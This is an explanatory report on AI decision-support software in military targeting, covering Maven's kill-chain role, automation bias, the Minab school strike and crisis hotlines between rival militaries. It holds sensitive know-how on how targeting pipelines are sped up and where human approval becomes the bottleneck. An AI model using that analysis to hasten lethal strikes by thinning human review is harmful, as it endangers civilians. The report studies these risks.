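# AI-Assisted Targeting, Decision Speed and Crisis Hotlines Between Rival Militaries

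## What do "human in the loop" and "crisis communication" mean here?

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to find military targets, match them to weapons and recommend strikes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, list Iran, Gaza and Ukraine among the places where armed forces have used it. Its main attraction is speed. A crisis hotline is a communication link that rival governments or militaries set up in advance for urgent messages. The best known has connected Washington and Moscow since 1963. A hotline is only as fast as the people at each end, who have to find out what happened, agree on what to say and wait for a reply.

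An invented example shows how humans in the loop can approve strikes before crisis communication begins. Two rival navies, Blue and Red, patrol the same strait. At 02:10 an uncrewed Red boat with a navigation fault turns towards a Blue frigate. Software aboard the frigate classes the boat as an attacker and puts it at the top of a target list, followed by the Red coastal radar that seems to be guiding it. An officer reads the screen for ninety seconds and approves both strikes. Red's software detects the launch and recommends a missile against the frigate, a Red officer approves it, and by 02:16 both navies have fired. Red's defence ministry hears about the faulty boat at 02:40 and calls Blue's ministry, which answers at 02:50. Blue's ministry does not yet know what its own frigate did or why, and needs until 05:10 to give an explanation its minister will vouch for.

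In this story, a person approved every missile and the hotline worked. Can a hotline still stop a crisis when each side gains by acting first and software makes acting first easy? Some of the disagreement about this is over what the terms mean, so they need careful definitions from the start.

### The kill chain and the software inside it

The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. US doctrine has six steps. In "find", a sensor detects something that might be a target. "Fix" means identifying it and working out its exact location, and "track" means following it as it moves. In "target", staff choose a weapon, estimate the damage to anything nearby, check the law and the rules of engagement, and get approval. "Engage" means carrying out the strike. In "assess", sensors check whether the strike worked.

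The fourth step includes "target validation", a check that matters a good deal in a crisis. A glossary of military AI terms, written by US experts in an unofficial dialogue with China's Tsinghua University and published by Brookings (2024), defines it as asking whether a target is accurately located, whether rules restrict it, and whether hitting it still contributes to the commander's objectives. That last question is the only place in the chain where anyone has to ask what the strike is for.

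Software can enter the chain in two ways. One is through an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. The US military uses one such system, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry. An analyst picks one, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only what is already overhead. The system offers a bomb with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate, and the officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra harm against the chance that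 the target escapes. Three people deliberate, but everything they deliberate about came from the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone has activated it. US definitions rest on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles is therefore an autonomous weapon even though its technology is fairly old, while a frontier AI model that plans an entire air campaign for a general to sign is decision support. Some analysts think this distinction is wrong. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,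 argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and rewriting the official definition to match.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the system's actions once it is running. US policy sorts weapons in roughly the same way, into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous, and counts the last two as autonomous weapons.

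The US version of "human in the loop", the semi-autonomous weapon, is looser than the phrase suggests. Such a weapon may attack "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile qualifies because a person chose its target before launch, even if nobody can call it back. It is unclear how large a group can be. One flotilla presumably counts, and perhaps so does every boat of a certain type in the strait for the next hour, in which case one approval would cover many attacks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the ambiguity of "target groups" helps show why.

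### Which human?

All of these terms describe a person's relation to a weapon. A crisis between two states involves at least two other people, and "human in the loop" can shift unnoticed from referring to one person to referring to another.

Three human roles are involved. An operator approves a strike. A commander controls the tempo, meaning how fast strikes go out, who has to sign them, and whether they pause. An official, who might be a duty officer in a ministry, a general or a president, talks to the adversary. The Brookings glossary helps separate the first two roles by defining command as the authority to tell someone what to do, and control as the act of telling them, which people or systems can carry out without holding the authority themselves. The officer on the Blue frigate can refuse a shot, but she cannot order the fleet to hold fire or call Red's ministry.

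Some crude arithmetic on the invented crisis shows how the first person can be present throughout while the third has no time to act. Let *t* be the time one exchange of fire takes, and *T* the time until one government has an informed answer from the other. The number of exchanges that fit in before the answer is

*n* = *T* / *t*

If each exchange takes six minutes and an answer takes three hours, *n*, the number of exchanges before the answer arrives, is 30. Requiring an operator to approve every shot doesn't change *n* unless the operator is slow. Humans would approve every strike without knowing what the other side was thinking. Thirty is not a forecast, since ships run out of missiles and captains wait for orders, but it illustrates the direction of the effect. Software that halves *t*, the time per exchange, doubles *n*, and ministers and their staffs would have to work twice as fast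 to cancel that out.

If the commander orders Blue to hold fire, *t* increases from six minutes to however long the order lasts, which gives the official time to act. But the order leaves Blue's ships exposed if Red does not hold fire too.

### Engagement decisions and crisis decisions

The operator and the official also make different decisions. In an engagement decision, the operator chooses whether to strike one target, often in seconds or minutes. The choice depends on what the target is, where it is and whether the rules allow an attack. In a crisis decision, senior commanders or leaders choose whether to escalate, hold or back down, often over hours or days. That choice depends mostly on what the other side meant and will do next, which sensors do little to reveal.

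A military can have a human in the loop without crisis communication, even when everyone does their job well. The officer on the frigate had a fast boat closing on her ship at night, and I doubt many navies would fault her for firing.

Red's leaders know the boat had a fault, but Blue's leaders don't. Although the strike was reasonable as self-defence, it has committed Blue's leaders to a position in a crisis they had not heard of ten minutes earlier.

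This is how inadvertent escalation happens, in which a conflict grows more severe although neither side's leaders intended it. The Brookings glossary calls it unintentional escalation and defines it as a state's action crossing a line that one or more participants consider significant, without the state intending or expecting to cross it. That line may be one that only the rival recognizes. Suppose Red relies on that coastal radar for warning of air attacks on its mainland. Blue's officer believes she is defending a ship, but Red's leaders believe Blue is blinding them before a larger attack.

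The same glossary has an entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which takes two forms. In one, a design flaw or technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot halt quickly, or at all. In the other, which can happen without such a failure, governments have low confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate. The strait case fits the second form. Blue and Red lack information that a phone call can, at least in principle, supply.

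### Four kinds of hotline

Hotlines differ mainly in whom they connect. Some connect national leaders, like the Washington–Moscow link. Others connect defence ministries, and the most important example for the Pacific is the Defense Telephone Link, which the US and China agreed in 2008. A third kind connects local commanders, as US and Russian forces did over Syria. A fourth kind is for incident notification, in which one government tells another that something has gone wrong and that it was unintended. An AI incident channel would be a link of this fourth kind, used to report serious malfunctions or unintended actions of AI systems.

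In the strait, each channel would have had a different weakness. The leaders have the most authority but, at 02:16, the least information. The ministries can get the facts from their fleets, but slowly, and then somebody has to clear the message. If a Red squadron commander had known the boat was faulty, he could have radioed the frigate at 02:11, but the Blue captain would have had little reason to believe him. An incident channel with a standard form saves drafting time, but Red still has to discover the fault and be willing to admit it. All of these channels also depend on somebody answering, which has not always happened on real hotlines.

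### What the US rule requires

The main US policy on the first of the three people is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

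That is not a requirement for a human in the loop, although people often read it as one. The directive's policy section does not use the phrase. The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not have to mean manual control of it. A commander who decides, with due care, to switch on a system that then picks its own targets can satisfy the rule. US policy also does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association complained that the 2023 revision again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. Allies have not been much more precise. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists the US wording alongside Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

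Even the Pentagon describes its own directive on autonomous weapons inconsistently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's approval process for weapons that select and engage targets on their own, unless the official was using "loop" much more loosely. The confusion is old. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the building thought it banned autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine a basement full of killer robots.

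The directive is stricter on other points. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must break off or ask an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need.

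The directive has gaps that matter in a naval crisis. It exempts autonomous systems from senior review if they defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, are supervised by an operator, and target equipment rather than people. There are good reasons for this, since no admiral can vet each incoming missile, but it means that some of the fastest automation at sea gets the lighter process. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to a US boat like Red's if the boat carried no weapon. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to extend it to them, with a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets.

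The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about September 3, and to review it every year after that. No public report of a new text seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may still have issued one, since the law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress of changes within 30 days, but a notice to a committee is not a public release.

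The rewrite will probably favour faster adoption, though its wording is harder to predict. The memorandum tells agencies to accelerate their use of AI, and asks for a directive that ensures "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week after the signing. He said the "compressed" timetable raised serious questions about the analysis behind any changes. He worried that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might deliberately manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident. In that case, Blue would first have to persuade Red on the phone that it had not meant to fire.

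The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from failures of AI systems, including failures that an adversary causes. The definition does not include telling another government about a failure.

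## How does AI shorten the time from detecting a target to striking it?

AI shortens the time from detection to strike mostly by doing clerical work. Before a commander can decide on a strike, staff have to gather reports from sensors that use different formats, find the object of interest in hours of video, copy its location into another system, and work out which aircraft or artillery battery can reach it. Software now does much of this in minutes. The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, though most public information about its speed comes from people who built, bought or run it.

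### One target's path through Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military work, beginning with analyzing drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting software, drawing on Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

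Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a road and a drone films it. Maven puts the video on a single map along with satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and the positions of friendly units. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate terminals and sometimes worked from printouts. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

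Next, a computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it. There is too much imagery for any staff to search by hand. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. A person then confirms or rejects the model's label. CSIS calls this check quick and straightforward, but that is less reassuring when there are several hundred labels to check.

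Once someone has confirmed the launcher, the software ranks the weapons that could hit it, and the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel needs. The user picks one and sends the order from the same screen. Sensor feeds then show the result. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can also use the damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

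Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that targeting used to involve eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". He also said, in remarks that appear in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes with the detections already marked. These changes save time before and after the "engage" step of the kill chain, but they don't make aircraft fly faster.

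### What language models add

Large language models let an analyst question all this data in plain English and ask for possible courses of action. The Pentagon added them to Maven in late 2024, using Anthropic's Claude. Such models can also find patterns over time across thousands of detections, Sean Batir told Manson. Batir is a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses US satellite imagery.

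He said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. That extends the software's use from engagement decisions to crisis decisions. The software's fluent account of Red's plans could reach Blue's commander hours before Red's own explanation does. CSIS cites no test of how often such interpretations are right.

Accounts differ on how close the language model gets to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. Both accounts may describe the same thing, since a ranked list of points of interest is nearly a target list.

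Claude may not stay in the system. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove it after Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Work to speed up targeting has continued despite the dispute. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), published in June, describes a tool built on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

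### How much faster?

The best-known figure is about staffing. In the Scarlet Dragon exercise series, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS dates this to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), dates it to 2022. Both accounts seem to come from one 2024 study by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, so they probably shouldn't count as two confirmations.

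The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. The 2003 cell was looking for an enemy who hid and shot back, and its mistakes killed people. In an exercise, the organizers place the targets to be found. The figure is also evidence that a small staff kept up with a large one, but not that it was faster. Still, even if the real cut in staff were tenfold rather than a hundredfold, it would matter. A headquarters that once ran out of analysts can now work on many more targets at once.

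CSIS reports that the US used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. It calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed, but does not give the earlier number.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure the time from detection to strike. On the opening day of a planned campaign, forces mostly work through a list that staff prepared in advance. Central Command had reviewed targets before the operations began, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were within range. By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, so they averaged around 320 a day after the first, about a third of the opening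 rate.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson quotes in her book, claims that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The claim comes without any account of what the agency timed or how. It is also unclear whether the two gains multiply to a fiftyfold speedup or add up to a fifteenfold one.

Officers seem to want the software. A senior official said at a conference that the Pentagon had about 50,000 Maven users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This growth is decent evidence that Maven saves its users work, but it is no evidence that their strikes are better.

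### Why the pressure moves to the person who approves

An illustrative example shows what a gain like this does to the human part of the chain. Suppose a strike takes 120 minutes to prepare: 105 minutes to detect and analyse the target, and 15 for a person to approve the attack. If AI speeds up detection and analysis by a factor *s* and leaves approval alone, the total in minutes is

total = 15 + 105 / *s*

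| | Before AI | Analysis 10 times faster | Analysis 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and analysis | 105 min | 10.5 min | 2.1 min |
| Human approval | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 120 min | 25.5 min | 17.1 min |
| Approval's share of the total | 12.5% | 59% | 88% |

Making the analysis ten times faster makes the whole chain less than five times faster, because the officer's approval still takes 15 minutes. Approval therefore grows from an eighth of the total time to more than half. Even if the software took no time, the chain would still take 15 minutes, so it can be at most eight times faster unless approval also speeds up. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

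Anyone trying to save more time will therefore look at the officer's approval. Before AI, halving the approval time would have saved 7.5 of the 120 minutes, about 6%, too little to justify a dispute with the lawyers. With AI, the same 7.5 minutes are 29% of the total, while doubling the software's speed again would save only 5.25 minutes.

A steady stream of targets makes the problem worse. Suppose one team analyses targets one at a time and one officer takes 15 minutes to approve each. In the old system, a target reaches her every 105 minutes, so she is idle most of the day. If analysis becomes ten times faster, one arrives every 10.5 minutes, and about 20 are waiting by the end of a 12-hour shift. Her commander can appoint more officers, let the targets wait, or tell her to hurry. Appointing more officers would be best, but few people have the necessary authority and legal and local knowledge,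 and part of the software's appeal is that it needs fewer staff. To keep up alone, she would have to approve a strike every 10.5 minutes, or every 2.1 minutes if the fiftyfold figure were true. At that pace, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, becomes a serious worry.

In a long war, ammunition supply may limit the pace of strikes more than human approval does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units with faster targeting will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up as well. Stanley made a similar point in September, when he asked whether US supply chains could sustain the pace of the Iran campaign for months or years. In the first hours of a crisis, however, magazines are full, and a commander can shorten the approval step with a single order.

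Those first hours are also when a hotline would have to work. An informed answer took three hours in the strait. In that time, the 120-minute chain could complete one strike and the 25.5-minute chain could complete seven.

### Fast at hitting what?

The White House said the 13,000 targets in Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. It said all were legitimate, while The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The total does not show whether every target was legitimate, because a destroyed launcher, decoy or empty shed counts the same. It also does not show whether Iran lost any ability it needed to keep fighting.

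Public accuracy figures are few and old. In March 2026, the Military Times article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still relied on Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024. In that data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

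The software has probably improved a good deal since the Scarlet Dragon assessment. CSIS writes that by all accounts its performance has risen dramatically, but gives no new accuracy figure. Even a current figure would cover only part of the problem, because it would measure whether the software can tell a truck from a tank, not whether it can tell if the people in the truck are fighters.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was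 in it.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where the US introduced Maven's AI in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose. The US was stepping up its air campaign there in the same period, so the software may not have caused the rise. But the finding is evidence against the claim that better detection alone makes strikes safer.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and an adjacent pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The school building had once been part of a military base.

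In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported on the strike. According to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, the mission found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. It also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

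The best-supported explanation for the mistake is an out-of-date record. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but used a digital tool with no connection to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command carried it out. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

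AI's role is much less certain, and the reporting on it has changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* treated the early speculation about AI as wrong. In May, Klare cited a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but described AI's role as unclear.

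Bloomberg later went further, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it in its recommended sites for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. The report did not suggest that software ordered or carried out the attack.

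An official told Egypt Independent that the inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, and blamed the delay since then on failures going back years. The Pentagon had not published the findings by late October and seems not to have done so by early December. So nobody has established that AI caused the strike. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven's list repeated an error that people had left in the records, and the people who read the list did not catch it.

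Staff without any AI could have made the same mistake. In 1999 US planners relied on outdated maps and databases and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. To determine whether speed contributed, an investigator would want to know how many entries each officer at Central Command had to check before the war began and how long each check lasted. Those numbers are not public.

### Ukraine, Israel and China

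Other militaries use similar software, though even less public evidence is available about its speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments as systems that combine intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting.

Delta gives Ukrainian units a shared map of the battlefield, much like Maven's. Ukrainian developers are less impressed by software that recognizes targets automatically. One told Livingstone that it captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. That fits the Pentagon's old figures for bad conditions and suggests that a rival who expects computer vision will hide from it.

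Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while its Lavender system marks individual people as suspected militants. An analyst can check a yellow box around a launcher by looking at the picture, but checking Lavender's label properly takes slow intelligence work because a picture doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group.

Chinese forces have experimented with decision support for both tactical and strategic decisions. They have not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no equivalent of the Iran campaign to judge them by. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could draw on the Pentagon's public claims about Maven. Washington would have to guess how quickly Chinese forces can strike a target after detecting it, unless US intelligence agencies know more than is public.

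### Could the saved time go into better decisions?

Faster preparation does not have to mean faster strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that decision-support systems could help fewer people plan air operations and resupply ammunition faster "while maintaining quality and human judgement". They note that commanders made terrible errors long before AI, despite large staffs and careful procedures. They find AI attractive partly because it never tires and may spot patterns people miss.

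Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March that before such software, staff spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% assembling it. If that is even roughly right, commanders could give people several times as long to think and still act sooner than before. In the 120-minute example, the total would still fall to 55.5 minutes even if the approval time tripled from 15 minutes to 45.

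The case for careful checking is strongest for targets that don't move. A mobile launcher may be gone in half an hour, but staff can check a building long before a war starts. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have caught the school in Minab with almost no delay.

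Commanders may use the time AI saves to strike faster rather than to deliberate longer. The CSET report suggests revisiting the 72 hours that US forces allow for planning each day's air sorties, which would shorten the planning itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, praised AI in March for helping leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Officials tend to promise both faster decisions and better judgment, but no published data show whether the time spent reviewing each target in Iran went up or down. A commander who fears that whoever strikes first will come out better has a reason to choose speed.

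The saved time could also be used for diplomacy. In the example, the software saves 94.5 minutes, so a commander could in principle hold a finished strike plan for that long while a ministry waits for the other side to answer a hotline call.

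## Does a human who has seconds to approve a strike still decide?

A person who approves a strike has made a real decision only if she could have noticed an error in the recommendation. To do that, she has to understand the situation. Researchers on "situation awareness" divide this understanding into perception, comprehension and projection, and *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applies these levels to targeting. Perception means registering what is there, such as a boat, its speed and its heading. Comprehension means working out what those facts mean. For example, a boat that turns towards a frigate may be attacking, or its steering may have failed. Projection means anticipating what happens next if she fires and if she doesn't. Each level builds on the one below it and takes additional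 time.

In the invented strait crisis, the officer on the Blue frigate had ninety seconds for two targets. That was probably enough time to perceive the boat and settle on an explanation for it, but it was not enough to work out how Red would interpret the loss of its coastal radar. Nothing on her screen would have helped her with that.

Other officers may get less time. ARI imagines one aboard a destroyer in the South China Sea who sees a fast attack boat with a 94% confidence score. She has time to read the score but not to ask what the other 6% contains, or whether the radio signal the software linked to the boat really comes from it.

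### Why operators tend to say yes

The operator sees the recommendation but usually not the evidence against it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on fast, intuitive thinking to explain how this affects judgment. People build the best story they can from what they see and neglect what is missing. Their later judgments also stay close to the first answer they were given. Slower, more analytical thinking could correct this, but intuition often prevails when time is short.

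Fear of blame also encourages officers to accept the software's recommendations, because they will answer personally if they override it and turn out to be wrong, but can point to the software if they accept a bad recommendation.

The number of targets adds to the pressure. An officer with twenty waiting cannot go back through the intercepts and images behind each one. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reviewers who redo the software's analysis lose most of the time it saved, but if they don't redo it, their purpose is unclear. In practice they do a sanity check. The piece acknowledges that this has real value because people catch some obvious software errors, but a sanity check cannot establish that the software's reasoning was right.

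A confidence score makes a recommendation look as if someone has already checked it, and the score is easy to misread. Suppose software flags 94% of attacking boats and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. If 1,000 fast boats approach a fleet in wartime and half are attackers, the software flags 470 attackers and 30 harmless boats, so 94% of its warnings are right. On a peacetime patrol, perhaps 20 boats in 1,000 are attackers. The software then flags about 19 attackers and 59 harmless boats, so 24% of its warnings are right.

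The software is the same in both cases. A careful designer would account for the rarity of attacks in the score, but would have to estimate how rare they are, and the right estimate changes when a crisis starts.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile heading for the battery's radar. Drawing on John Hawley's 2017 report on Patriot automation, ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and concludes that the operator was nominally in control but in effect a witness.

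Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry put it at about a minute. It found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. If the inquiry was right, a longer wait might have saved the Tornado even if the crew had thought no harder about the decision, because the sensors would have collected more data.

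The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any shot. In April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to ARI, a tactical director had ordered the launchers to "ready" status to prepare, and the system fired automatically. He either didn't know that it would or forgot under stress, so more time to decide might not have helped him.

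Stress can also lead people to reject correct advice from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode the system with their own mistaken judgment. The paper calls this tendency to reject good automated advice "algorithm aversion".

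### What experiments have found

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and medicine. They distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore not solve the problem, because an officer who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong 94 times out of 100 has little reason to keep checking.

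Until recently, hardly any experiments had tested soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw advice that the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

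The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
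| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% understates bias because it is a share of all rounds, including those with correct advice. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and AI background. On that measure, cadets accepted about one in twelve wrong recommendations, and the public accepted nearly one in five.

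Kahn and colleagues interpret the 44.4% as algorithm aversion, but I doubt the figure shows that. If about half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, cadets failed to follow it in 229 of roughly 258 cases, or nearly 90%. They had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, so it is more likely that most of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be sensible. In the experiment, however, the advice was right equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a label that carried no information. A confidence score might influence people in the same way.

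The study offers encouraging but limited evidence about training. Cadets knew more about AI than the public and were harder to mislead. But they were students earning a tiny amount of course credit, and they considered one aircraft at a time with no commander waiting for an answer. The design also could not detect errors of omission. The cadets and the public took the survey at different times, and chatbots became widespread in between.

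Adding a human check can even make a system less safe. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. She argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But catapult launches are an easy case because engineers can test them thousands of times and agree on the right answer, which nobody can do for the intentions of an unfamiliar boat.

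### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by the Lavender system before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. They also reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Checking that the target is male would not catch a man whom Lavender had mistaken for a militant.

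The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian in April 2024, it said it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of seconds-long decisions were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting in The Washington Post, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

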